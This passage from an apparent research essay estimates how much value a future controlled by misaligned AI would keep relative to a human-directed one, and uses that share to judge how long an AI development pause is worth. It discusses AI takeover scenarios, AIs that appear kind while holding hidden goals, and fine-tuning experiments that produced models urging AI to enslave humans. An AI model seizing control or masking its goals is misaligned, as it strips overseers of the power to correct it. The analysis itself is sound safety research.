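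Commenters argued that this test would be hard to run. A simulated civilisation might build a misaligned AI of its own before anyone had finished judging the civilisation. And a full simulation always uses less computing power than the civilisation running it, so its creators could never observe the simulated beings making a decision on the scale of ours. The creators would have to predict that decision, which requires an understanding of alien societies that nobody has. Christiano thought that rerunning evolution would allow enough experiments to make good predictions.

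The more important problem for estimating *v* is that no company builds AI this way. Christiano's favoured successor evolved among others like itself and had reasons to cooperate. A modern AI learns to predict text and then to earn rewards, so his argument gives little support for it as a successor. An AI that took over would also fail his test almost by definition, because seizing control from people who hadn't offered it shows that the AI isn't generous to civilisations in a weaker position.

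### Shares below zero

Some of Christiano's readers thought the share could easily be negative. One, who had co-written a paper on risks of astronomical suffering, pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently. An AI that needed huge numbers of workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason. People evolved some empathy, which might restrain them from doing this, but a ruling AI with no rivals would have no need for it.

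In another online discussion, a respondent guessed that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value possible by the respondent's own values, and that AI control would achieve about a ninth. The ratio of the second to the first gives a *v* of about one sixth, which is within Greenblatt's range and rests on much the same reasoning. Those guesses leave out "acausal trade", in which civilisations that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The respondent thought such trade might supply perhaps half of the value of a future under misaligned AI. A critic replied that misaligned AIs might use the same kind of influence to threaten or exploit others, and thought a future they controlled had negative expected value.

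The respondent also guessed that the worst possible use of a computer might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, using 2% of the endowment for the worst experiences would cancel the value of using 10% for the best ones. An estimate of *v* = 0.1 therefore requires some confidence that AIs would produce almost no extreme suffering, even by accident. Accidental suffering would probably be much milder than deliberately designed suffering, for the same reason that accidental happiness would be sparse.

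Aliens complicate the comparison with an empty universe, because AIs from Earth would destroy value as well as create it if they took over galaxies that a morally valuable species would otherwise have settled. One of Christiano's commenters concluded that a worthless but expanding AI would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. The respondent who gave the one-sixth figure also thought misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth at all. On that view, human extinction during a pause would lose less value than in the earlier calculations, because aliens might use the galaxies we never reached.

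### Evidence from current models

Experiments on existing AI systems bear on some of these arguments, though only indirectly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The new model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples wanted insecure code for a class.

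The experiment supports Greenblatt's worry that training can leave goals nobody intended. It also fits Barnett's claim that AIs think in human concepts, since the model behaved like a villain from human stories rather than a paperclip maximiser. But Soares's point about overlap implies that villains with human concepts may be worse than paperclip maximisers.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues looked for stable preferences in models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they were ranking outcomes on a single scale. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, which its developers surely hadn't intended. If consistent but unintended values become more common as models improve, *v* depends on what those values are, and the GPT-4o result suggests that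 training on human data doesn't guarantee good ones. However, choosing between two written descriptions is very different from governing.

Evidence about welfare is weaker still. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 included a preliminary welfare assessment. The model avoided harmful tasks fairly consistently. When two copies talked to each other without a task, they nearly always ended up discussing consciousness and expressing gratitude. A conscious system might behave like this, but so might an unconscious one that had learned from millions of human conversations about consciousness. Anthropic didn't claim to know whether the model had any welfare.

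Barnett sees the usually kind behaviour of most current models as a reason for optimism. He notes that developers strongly select for AIs that act in an almost inhumanly altruistic way, and he doubts that such systems would be completely alien underneath. Shah answered that "inhumanly" altruistic behaviour is itself a difference from people. More importantly, developers would train an AI to seem kind whatever its goals were, so kindness is weak evidence about those goals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI has values that would make a good future, and that it would behave kindly in tests 95% of the time if its values were good and 80% of the time if they were bad. Seeing it behave kindly would then raise the chance that its values are good only to about 23%.

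The systems that matter for *v* would also be far more capable than these. They would have had time to reflect on their goals and build successors, and nobody could correct them. If an AI that had always seemed kind took control from people who had trained it not to, the takeover would be much better evidence about its values than all the earlier tests.

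## What if futures under human direction also fall far short?

The retained share, *v*, is a fraction of the value of a human-directed future, and that value may be far below what people could achieve.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, measures futures against the best one people could feasibly achieve, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. He splits the expected value of the future into two parts. Surviving is the probability that civilisation gets through this century without a near-total loss of value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if civilisation gets through, as a share of the best feasible future's value.

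His illustration uses numbers close to his own views, 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to an expected value of 8%. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as eliminating catastrophe. The factor of 36 depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to 361 if Surviving is 95% and Flourishing 5%, and falls to about two if they are 65% and 50%.

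He used to estimate Flourishing at below 1%, raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in the series, and then settled on 5 to 10%.

These figures measure how much there is to gain and don't account for how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill and Philip Trammell, who wrote up the model with him, say that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it is probably because progress is too hard.

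Flourishing is not quite the value of a human-directed future, because the two men count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If AIs seized power and built something worth 5% of the best feasible future, that would count as surviving and enter the Flourishing average. The two men considered separating futures by whether humans control them, but found the dividing line too blurry. A cost-benefit estimate of a pause still has to draw that line. Let H be the value of a human-directed future and M the value of a misaligned one, both as shares of the best feasible future. The retained share is *v* = M/H.

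### Why the best futures may be hard to reach

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be near-best. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, which often even the victims did not see as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we too live with great wrongs we don't recognize. They suggest that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare.

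They then imagine a future without such obvious faults, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. Even this future could miss most of its potential. If value grows with the number of good lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than one solar system. Digital minds might vastly outnumber people, and if people owned them like software, most of the population could be much worse off than necessary. Giving digital minds the vote would soon give them control, which would be disastrous on moral views that prize distinctively human values. Often, no choice would be acceptable to every reasonable moral view.

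A toy model shows how a single mistake can do so much damage. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth roughly 6.5% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile, which is close to MacAskill's estimate. The match depends on choosing five factors, since with two the figure would be about 26%.

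Moorhouse and MacAskill define these shares using gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best one if securing it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would much rather have the certain future therefore thinks it is worth more than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they argue that it is surprisingly hard to specify a plausible moral view on which most pleasant futures come close to the best.

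A future worth only a small share of the best one need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth about that little, yet it would still contain real joy and freedom.

### The ratio sets the break-even pause

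With H and M in place of 1 and *v*, going ahead is worth H − *p*(H − M), and pausing is worth (1 − *c*T)[H − *p*′(H − M)]. The break-even pause becomes:

T\* = Δp(H − M) / (c[H − p′(H − M)])

Doubling both H and M doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so T\* stays the same. Dividing the top and bottom by H gives the earlier formula in *v*. The break-even pause therefore doesn't depend on how far people would fall short of the best future, provided misaligned AIs would fall short in the same proportion.

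Suppose H is 0.1 and M is 0.05, so people would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future and a misaligned future would achieve 5%. Then *v* is 0.5, and reducing the risk brings half the benefit it would if misaligned futures were worth nothing. For a pause that cuts takeover risk from 20% to 10%, with an annual loss of 1%, the break-even length is 5.3 years. With M still at 0.05 but people assumed to achieve the best feasible future, it would be 10.5 years.

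Whether a published estimate of *v* should be divided by H therefore depends on what it compares misaligned AI with. Soares compared it with fully aligned superintelligence, so his implied share of 0.001 would rise to 0.01 if people would achieve a tenth of what that superintelligence could. The change hardly matters because both shares are so low. Greenblatt's 10 to 30% already compares AIs with people as he expects them to behave, so dividing it by H would count human failings twice.

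The possibility of aliens also changes the ratio, because a future without a civilisation from Earth could still have value. MacAskill and Trammell estimate about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Suppose aliens would use half of the resources we would have used, just as well as people would, and that a civilisation from Earth would split those disputed resources with them. A human-directed future worth 0.1 would then displace 0.025 of alien value, as would a misaligned future worth 0.05 that expanded equally far. The net values are 0.075 and 0.025, so *v* falls from a half to a third.

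Another of their arguments lowers the value of H that applies to reducing risk. They imagine two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Average Flourishing is 10%. But anyone who learns that they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that they live in the badly run state, where catastrophe was much more likely, so expected Flourishing drops to 1.9%.

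For a pause, the relevant H is the value of human-directed futures in the worlds that the pause would save from takeover. If M is 0.01 in both states, *v* looks like 0.1 on the average figures but is about 0.53 in the saved worlds, and each percentage point of risk removed is worth only a tenth as much as the average figures suggest. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge a possible opposite effect. If a given amount of computing power can yield far more capability than people expect, both the danger from AI and the value that a good future could produce would be higher. An international pause also requires countries to cooperate, so it would happen mainly in worlds that are better run than average.

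### When waiting changes the futures themselves

So far a pause has changed only the chance of takeover and the losses from delay. It might also change how good either future would be. Write ΔH for the change in the value of a human-directed future and ΔM for the change in a misaligned one. Before subtracting the losses from delay, the two options are worth:

Going ahead = (1 − p)H + pM

Pausing = (1 − p′)(H + ΔH) + p′(M + ΔM)

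Subtracting one from the other and collecting the terms gives:

Gain from pausing = Δp(H − M) + (1 − p′)ΔH + p′ΔM

The term Δ*p*(H − M) is the usual gain from lower risk. (1 − *p*′)ΔH is the change in the value of human-directed futures, multiplied by the chance that people keep control after the pause. *p*′ΔM is the change in the value of misaligned futures, multiplied by the chance of a takeover despite the pause. Either change can be negative.

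With H = 0.1, M = 0.05 and risk again falling from 20% to 10%, the risk term is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. If the pause also raises H from 0.10 to 0.11, that adds 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, nearly twice the benefit of lower risk. The largest delay loss worth accepting then rises from 5.3% to 13.5%. If H instead falls to 0.09, the total gain is −0.004, and no pause is worthwhile even though it halves the chance of a takeover.

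The table gives the proportional fall in H that would cancel the entire benefit of lower risk, before any loss from delay.

| Retained share (*v*) | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | Risk falls from 11% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.011% |

Nobody can predict a treaty's effect on the long-run future to within 1%. Someone who puts *v* at 0.9 should therefore care mostly about whether a pause would leave people better or worse at running the world. The limits are much looser on Lifland's estimate that a ten-year plan would cut takeover risk from 75% to 28%. The plan would then break even if it made futures under human direction 65% less valuable for *v* = 0, or 6.5% less valuable for *v* = 0.9.

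Improving H can also justify a pause when lowering takeover risk cannot. At *v* = 1, misaligned futures are worth as much as human-directed ones, so removing takeover risk gains nothing. But a pause that made human-directed futures 5% better and left a 10% chance of takeover would break even at 43 years with an annual loss of one in 1,000.

The high-end figure for the annual loss, *c*, already includes the chance that later people will want worse things than we do. An estimate that includes changing values in ΔH should remove them from *c* to avoid counting them twice.

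### What people might do with the time

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, by a supporter of a global moratorium, lists dangers that would remain even if developers learned to align AI, including coups by people who control it, cruelty to digital minds, conflicts that cause vast suffering, and moral error. As in the product model, solving all but one might not be enough, and a pause gives people more time to work on all of them at once.

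The moratorium's supporter doesn't think we can rely on aligned superintelligence to solve these problems for us. If the system's values are fixed, its developers must get the moral philosophy right beforehand. If the system obeys its operators and lets them change its goals, whoever gets access first could use it to take over the world.

A commenter proposed a middle option, an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power but allows changes to its values through a legitimate process that many parties approve. The supporter replied that nobody knows how to specify even that much, and that a mistake in the fixed part would be permanent. Another commenter thought alignment would leave only a political struggle over whose values the system gets. The supporter agreed that this was one way to see it, but gave good people "basically zero chance" of winning. On this view, H is very low without a pause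 because the likely human-directed future is a dictatorship.

MacAskill also thinks that slowing the period of very rapid AI progress would give decision-makers and institutions more time to react. His suggestions include mandatory safety tests, limits on new chips and power stations, and perhaps wages for AIs, which would slow development and might be fairer to them.

How much a pause achieves may depend on when it happens. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could speed up work on the problems, perhaps making the pause ten times as useful. He thought a pause soon after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Another replied that an early pause could set a precedent for later ones. He also feared that AI would speed up mathematics and engineering, where answers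 are easy to check, long before it helped with philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, a pause to improve AI's judgement in philosophy and strategy would be most useful before AI becomes that capable in mathematics and engineering.

### How a pause could make things worse

Barnett's fear that the surveillance used to enforce a pause would do lasting harm is a concern about H. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) includes permanent global tyranny among the possible results of a pause. In the formula, a stable tyranny would lower H but would not add to takeover risk, because humans would still be in charge.

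MacAskill has a related worry about the more practical ways to slow down. A country with a large lead could stop and start development, and so could a single international project, but either might become one extremely powerful entity. He therefore prefers to spread power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or a fully global project. He concludes that plans for a single project to build superintelligence look worse if the quality of the future matters as well as its safety.

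In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a conversation from August 2026, the two participants disagreed about who would write the rules. One began in favour of a pause. The other, antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, hopes that capable and benevolent AIs will quickly gain political influence. Antra expected professional political operators to exploit public fear and rewrite any careful plan. Antra also doubted that a ban on training new systems could last more than three or four years without cheating, because people can benefit from AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, while using it secretly. If so, a pause would give an advantage to whoever was most willing to break it.

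Antra's optimistic guess was that regulation after an incident would have a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of permanently damaging the prospects for alignment. Antra was arguing about alignment, but the same odds can apply to H. Suppose good rules would raise H from 0.10 to 0.11 and bad ones would lower it to 0.08. H would then fall by 0.005 on average. Multiplying by the 90% chance that people keep control gives an expected loss of 0.0045, which cancels nine-tenths of the benefit of halving the takeover risk in the earlier example.

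The other participant left more wary of a pause, but still thought someone should prepare a good plan in advance. Political operators would be even more likely to ruin a response that governments improvised after a disaster. As with the chance of a permanent ban, ΔH should be measured against what frightened governments would do otherwise.

### Giving misaligned AIs better values

People could also use a pause to make a takeover less bad. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing Earth and use the rest of the universe for its own civilisation. He would like AIs to be uncertain about morality and to have a good method for improving their moral views. He argues that a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them.

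With a 10% chance of takeover after the pause, M has to change by nine times as much as H to have the same effect, though there may be more room to change M. In the running example, doubling M from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.005, as much as the whole risk term. But if developers would have given AIs better values without a pause, M rises either way. The improvement then doesn't count as a benefit of the pause, and the risk term shrinks because takeovers are less bad.

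Like Greenblatt, MacAskill thinks a takeover would suggest that developers had failed to instil good values. He also expects companies to want predictable systems that accept correction, which is in tension with building AIs that act on their own view of what is good.

A pause could instead lower M. Antra argued that heavy human restrictions would push AIs into treating people as adversaries, and that such a relationship is very hard to repair. An AI that took over after years as an adversary might treat people worse than one that had been on better terms with them. There is little evidence either way, and the effect would probably raise *p*′ as well.

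People also disagree about what would count as an improvement. Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures are recognisably human, and a "worthy successor" view, on which they are radically different from us. A pause that kept AIs closer to present human values would raise M on the "humanity forever" view but might lower it on the "worthy successor" view.

### A model of human and AI goals

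One contributor to the EA Forum tried to make these comparisons in a spreadsheet. The results depend on how morally good the goals of a superintelligence and of future people would be, how far superintelligence would increase or reduce human agency (the proportion of decisions that follow somebody's expressed preferences), and how an intervention would change each of these. The spreadsheet compares a world where superintelligence arrives suddenly with one where safety research booms and one where AI governance achieves one of its aims.

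Answers to the questions about goals would roughly give M and H. The formula assumes that either people or AIs end up in control. Treating agency as a proportion has the advantage of allowing for shared control. If value varies linearly with the share of decisions each side makes, the same formula works with *p* as the AIs' share.

The model's creator found that the results depended largely on whether AIs would be conscious and whether human moral progress is reliable. The creator was optimistic about progress, reasoning that bad systems create discontent and tend to give way as long as people keep collective leverage over would-be rulers. People in the seventeenth century commonly accepted slavery and witch trials. Even if it had taken a hundred times as long for people to stop accepting them, the delay would have taken only about 0.006% of the 500 million years that the Earth may remain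 habitable. On this view, H improves with time, and an overlong pause does little lasting harm.

The inputs are guesses, and the contributor posted the model as an unpolished draft without full fact-checking. The model also needs a single scale of moral goodness, but people with different views of H and M disagree about that scale. The optimism about progress is based on evidence from one species over a few centuries, and Moorhouse and MacAskill would answer that the same centuries brought factory farming. That optimism also depends on people keeping their leverage over rulers, which critics of an enforced pause expect them to lose.

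## How should uncertainty about the retained share be handled?

Published guesses at the retained share, *v*, run from a thousandth to about 1, and nobody has strong grounds for any single figure. Most people who think about it will spread their credence over a range, so they need a rule for making a decision based on that range.

### When the average is enough

Suppose that *v* has no connection with how much a pause would lower the takeover risk, or with how much each year of delay loses. Then only the average of *v* matters. Someone who puts 50% on *v* = 0, 40% on 0.5 and 10% on 1 has an average of 0.3:

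0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

Someone who is uncertain about the retained share, *v*, but whose expected value for it is 0.3 should accept the same pauses as someone who is certain that *v* is 0.3. For a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk and an annual loss of one in 1,000, both should accept a pause of up to about seven years.

The retained share *v* has to be averaged before it goes into the formula. Under that annual loss, a ten-year pause must remove one percentage point of risk if *v* is 0 and two points if *v* is 0.5, and no reduction is large enough if *v* is 1. Averaging those three requirements gives no finite number, which would wrongly imply that a 10% credence in parity rules out every pause. Using the average *v* of 0.3 instead gives a requirement of 1.4 points.

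All of this assumes risk neutrality. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses theories that drop this assumption, such as risk-weighted expected utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, though the paper ultimately doesn't endorse them. One simple version squares the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. For a pause that cuts takeover risk from 20% to 10%, with the credences above, this raises the largest delay loss worth accepting from 7.5% to 14.3%. If *v* were known to be 0.3, the figure would still be 13.7%, so nearly all of the rise comes from aversion to takeover risk rather than to uncertainty about *v*.

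### A small chance of something terrible

Moving ten points of credence from *v* = 0 to *v* = −5, a future whose suffering outweighs five times the good that people would have achieved, lowers the average from 0.3 to −0.2. The break-even pause in the same example then rises from seven years to twelve. Each further point moved from 0 to −5 lowers the average by 0.05, while a point moved from 0 to 1 raises it by only 0.01. A person's beliefs about the worst few percent of cases can therefore affect the estimate more than their beliefs about the ordinary ones.

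*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an EA Forum post, collects several arguments for taking these cases seriously. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected disvalue in the future comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from things accidentally passing a point of no return. In a comment on one of Barnett's essays, a reader described how this might happen. An AI that learns by reinforcement spreads to other star systems in search of resources. Because signals between the systems take years, it has to split into countless copies, each perhaps able to suffer, and their values drift apart until no correction can reach them all.

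On the other hand, an AI with the wrong goal will usually have no interest in minds. One participant in another online discussion thought that developers would have to be quite good at alignment to build an AI that wanted to create people and harm them, and that most mistakes would lead to a worthless universe. Soares expects roughly that result, and it was the most common answer when readers of his essay voted on what a takeover would bring. A contributor to *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* agrees that extreme outcomes largely determine the expected value of the future, but thinks the good extremes are more likely because more agents will aim at what is valuable than at what is terrible. That argument applies better to people than to misaligned AIs, few of which would aim at what we consider valuable.

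A small chance of a strong dystopia lowers the average of *v* more if people would achieve less of the best feasible future. Suppose the dystopia has a 0.5% chance, the most that Soares allows, and is five times as bad as the best feasible future is good. If people would achieve that best future, the dystopia has a retained share of −5 and lowers the average by only 0.025. If they would achieve a tenth of it, as MacAskill's upper estimate suggests, the retained share is −50 and the average falls by 0.25, which would cancel most of the 0.3 above.

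The ratio *v* doesn't work if human-directed futures have negative value on average, because dividing by a negative number reverses its meaning. One commenter on the option value post expects even reflective, human-controlled futures to be pretty terrible, because many people would accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous gains, or support harsh retribution. Some moral views also deny that a large enough benefit can always make up for a harm. Anyone who concludes from this that the average is negative has to compare the two futures directly, as H and M.

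### When the pause works best in the wrong worlds

The average is also misleading if *v* is linked to how well a pause works. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, misaligned AIs would keep 90% of the value and a pause would cut the takeover risk by four percentage points. In the other, they would keep 10% and a pause would do nothing. On average, the pause cuts the risk by two points and *v* is 0.5, so the gain appears to be one point. The true gain is half of 4 × 0.1, or 0.2 points, because the pause prevents only the takeovers that would have done little harm. At an annual loss of one in 1,000, the break-even pause falls from ten years to two. If the pause instead worked only where *v* is 0.1, the gain would be 1.8 points and the break-even pause would be 18 years.

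As with the value of human-directed futures, the correct figure for *v* is its average over the takeovers that a pause would prevent, which in the first case is 0.9. Written out, the gain is the product of the averages minus the covariance of Δ*p* and *v*:

Expected gain = (average Δp)(1 − average v) − Cov(Δp, v)

It is hard to say whether the retained share *v* and the risk reduction from a pause, Δ*p*, are positively or negatively correlated. If alignment is extremely hard, AIs will probably end up with alien goals and a few years of research may not help much, so *v* and Δ*p* are both low. This makes a pause look worse than the average values of *v* and Δ*p* suggest. If alignment is easy, *v* may be high because even misaligned AIs would have nearly the right goals, but the risk is already small, so a pause can't reduce it much. A pause then achieves the most when alignment is moderately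 hard.

An invented example has three equally likely worlds. In the easy one, a pause cuts the risk of takeover from 5% to 3%, and *v* is 0.7. In the middle one, it cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, and *v* is 0.3. In the hard one, it cuts the risk from 90% to 85%, and *v* is 0. Multiplying the average risk reduction by the average share of value lost in a takeover gives a gain of 8.2 points. Calculating the gain in each world and then averaging gives the correct figure, 8.9. The link between *v* and difficulty hardly matters here because most of the prevented takeovers happen in the middle world, where *v* is close to its average. Correcting for the link is worth doing for someone who expects a pause to help mainly in the easy world or mainly in the hard one.

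### Two envelopes

Averaging *v* is also a problem because *v* is a ratio. Suppose a misaligned future is worth 5% of the best feasible future, while a human-directed one is equally likely to be worth 10% or 90%. The two possible ratios, 0.5 and 0.056, average 0.28. But the average human-directed future is worth 50%, and dividing 5% by 50% gives a *v* of 0.1. The second method is right because it measures everything in one unit before dividing.

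That repair requires a common unit, which may not exist when the uncertainty is between moral theories. Say you give equal credence to two theories. Under one, the AI future is worth a tenth of the human future, and under the other it is worth ten times the human future. If you set the human future to 1, the AI future is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.05, and no pause is worthwhile. If you keep the same theories and credences but set the AI future to 1, the human future is worth 5.05. *v* is then about 0.2, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies eight years of delay at an annual loss of one in 1,000.

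This resembles an old puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or double. On average, it would then hold 1.25 times as much as yours (half of 0.5 plus half of 2), so you should switch. By the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

Brian Tomasik worked through the moral version in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. His central example compares sparing one human from pain with sparing two elephants, when you don't know whether the two elephants together matter twice as much as the human or half as much. The puzzle doesn't arise if the uncertainty is factual. For example, if you care about some measurable brain activity and know the figure for a human but not for an elephant, you can average the possibilities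 in human units. If both are equally likely, the two elephants have an expected value of 1.25 human units.

If the uncertainty is between two moral theories, there is no such fixed point, because neither theory determines how its numbers should be scaled against the other's. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what it recommends, but it does change the average across theories. In Tomasik's example, the elephants average 1.25 to the human's 1 before the multiplication, and the human averages 500.5 to the elephants' 251 after it.

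Uncertainty about *v* is both factual and moral. The factual questions include what goals a misaligned AI would have and how many beings it would create. The moral questions include whether it matters that a being without feelings gets what it wants, and whether a future loses something by not being human. An average like the 0.3 above is legitimate for the factual uncertainty, but it can hide an arbitrary choice if part of the spread comes from moral uncertainty.

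The size of the problem depends on how much the theories differ. If *v* is 0.1 under one theory and 0.5 under the other, the two methods give a combined *v* of 0.3 or 0.17, and break-even pauses of seven or about eight years. The choice of unit hardly matters when the same future is better under all the theories. It is a serious problem only for people who give substantial weight to a theory on which AIs would do much better than we would.

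### Ways of comparing theories

One proposal is to use human welfare as the unit for measuring the welfare of other beings. The argument is that we know our own pains and pleasures directly and understand those of other beings only by comparison. How much a chicken or an AI matters then depends on how far it has pains and pleasures like ours, which is a factual question, not a moral one. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends a related position. It accepts that Tomasik is right about some kinds of averaging, but denies that his objection applies to the Moral Weights Project, which estimates how much welfare different animals are capable of.

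Fixing the human unit does not favour humans. In the example with a tenth and ten times, it makes the AI future five times as good as ours, and an AI using its own unit would prefer our future by the same reasoning. A critic pointed out that this looks like a mistake. Someone who didn't yet know whether they were a human or an alien would weigh the two species one way, but once they found out, they would predictably give something up to help the other species more. The proposal's defender replied that the human and the alien should each anchor on an experience they have had, such as a stubbed toe, and convert units from there. He found this argument less convincing for disagreements between fundamentally different moral views, where value may rest on different things.

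Another option is the zero-one rule, which puts every theory on the same scale by counting its best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. If the outcomes are a human future, an AI future and an empty universe, the two theories above cancel exactly, *v* is 1 and no pause is worthwhile. With 60% credence in the theory that favours humans, *v* is 0.72 and the break-even pause in the running example is 2.8 years. These answers are moderate, but they depend on which outcomes are listed. If the pro-human theory also included a future of vast suffering worth −5, and the other theory did not, its values would run from −5 to 1. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would shrink its gap between the human and AI futures from 0.9 to 0.15, and the average would strongly favour the AIs. The theory would lose influence over ordinary cases because it included a much worse outcome. Tomasik rejects the rule as a general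 solution, and MacAskill has noted that it fails for theories with no best or worst outcome.

The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) covers more refined ways to scale theories statistically, such as giving each theory's valuations the same variance. A person could also avoid comparing theories and follow the one they find most plausible. Gustafsson argues that both approaches can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously.

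Following whichever theory seems more plausible can lead to a policy that every theory rejects in advance. Suppose a study is equally likely to leave you 51% confident in theory A or 51% confident in theory B. If it favours A, you will get an offer that gains 1 according to A and loses 10 according to B. If it favours B, the offer will gain 1 according to B and lose 10 according to A. If you follow the more plausible theory, you will accept whichever offer you get. But before the study, this policy loses more than 4 on average according to both theories, so you should refuse both offers.

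Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory has a faction and the factions bargain. Factions can split a charity budget more easily than a decision about a pause, but they might still trade. For example, a faction that favours human control could accept a shorter pause if the other faction agreed to spend the time on giving AIs values that would make them worthy of inheriting the future, since both factions would welcome that work.

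None of these methods is generally accepted. The safest approach for a cost-benefit estimate is to average over factual uncertainty within each moral view and report a separate break-even pause for each view, instead of combining the views into one *v*.

### Is our ignorance symmetric?

Barnett, by contrast, argued in an essay on the usual case for delay that an AI civilisation could easily be better or worse than a human one from an impartial utilitarian standpoint, and that we have almost no evidence about which. He therefore saw no reason to treat delay as the default, and thought the usual case for it relied on an unstated preference for the human species.

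Suppose he is right that the average of *v* is about 1. If physical waste is the only loss from delay, the average would have to be within about a millionth of 1 to rule out even a ten-year pause that cuts risk by one percentage point, and our ignorance about *v* doesn't justify that much precision. For example, with a 51% chance that *v* = 0.5 and a 49% chance that *v* = 1.5, the average is 0.99, and a ten-point cut in risk would justify a delay of about a million years.

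Barnett anticipated this. He objected that a policy that depends on 51% against 49% is too fragile, and that people who reasoned this way about everything would keep reversing themselves as fragile arguments came and went. He thinks that when the sign of an effect is unknown, better-understood costs should decide, mainly the costs to people alive now. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, and it is most persuasive if the better-understood costs are large. On any realistic view of background risk, they are far larger than the loss of starlight. For a ten-year pause that removes ten percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, the average of *v* has to be below 0.99 if the annual loss is one in 10,000, and below 0.9 if it is one in 1,000. Someone who believes in rough parity should therefore reject that pause at the higher loss.

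But ignorance probably does not lead to parity, because the two-envelopes problem applies here too. If a misaligned future is equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse than an aligned one, the expected *v* is 5.05 or 0.2, depending on which future's value is used as the unit. Neither unit is neutral, so having no opinion about the ratio does not settle *v*.

Several commenters also thought the evidence leaned towards human civilisation being more valuable than an AI one. One said that Barnett couldn't assert that the two had comparable value and leave everyone else to prove otherwise. Another argued that humans are the only guide we have to what we care about, so a world shaped by AIs with different concerns would probably be worse by our standards. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary the boundary looks.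 In the comments on *analyzing the moral value of unaligned ais*, Greenblatt gave a reason that doesn't depend on species, which is that other people who reflect carefully on what they want may well end up wanting roughly what he would want after reflection.

Barnett allows one exception to parity. In *Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs*, he wrote that alignment work could clearly be good by the standards of a utilitarian who cares about experience if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, though he wanted proof that it would. An expected-value estimate doesn't need proof, because any real chance that unaligned AIs would lack consciousness lowers the average of *v*. Unaligned AIs could offset this by having more welfare than people, but ignorance alone is no reason to assume they would.

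Other commenters rejected the impartial standpoint. One said that he valued human civilisation continuing over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that this was a significant part of what he cared about. Barnett accepted this as a legitimate preference, since he doesn't believe any moral view is objectively more reasonable than another, but said it wasn't impartial utilitarianism. They broadly agreed on where they differed. Even a weak preference of this kind has a large effect on the cost-benefit estimate. If AIs would do exactly as well as people on impartial grounds, and the survival of human civilisation adds 1% to the value of a human-directed future, *v* is 0.99. If physical loss is the only loss from delay, that is enough to decide in favour of a pause. With realistic background risk, a long pause would still have to reduce takeover risk by a large amount to be worthwhile.

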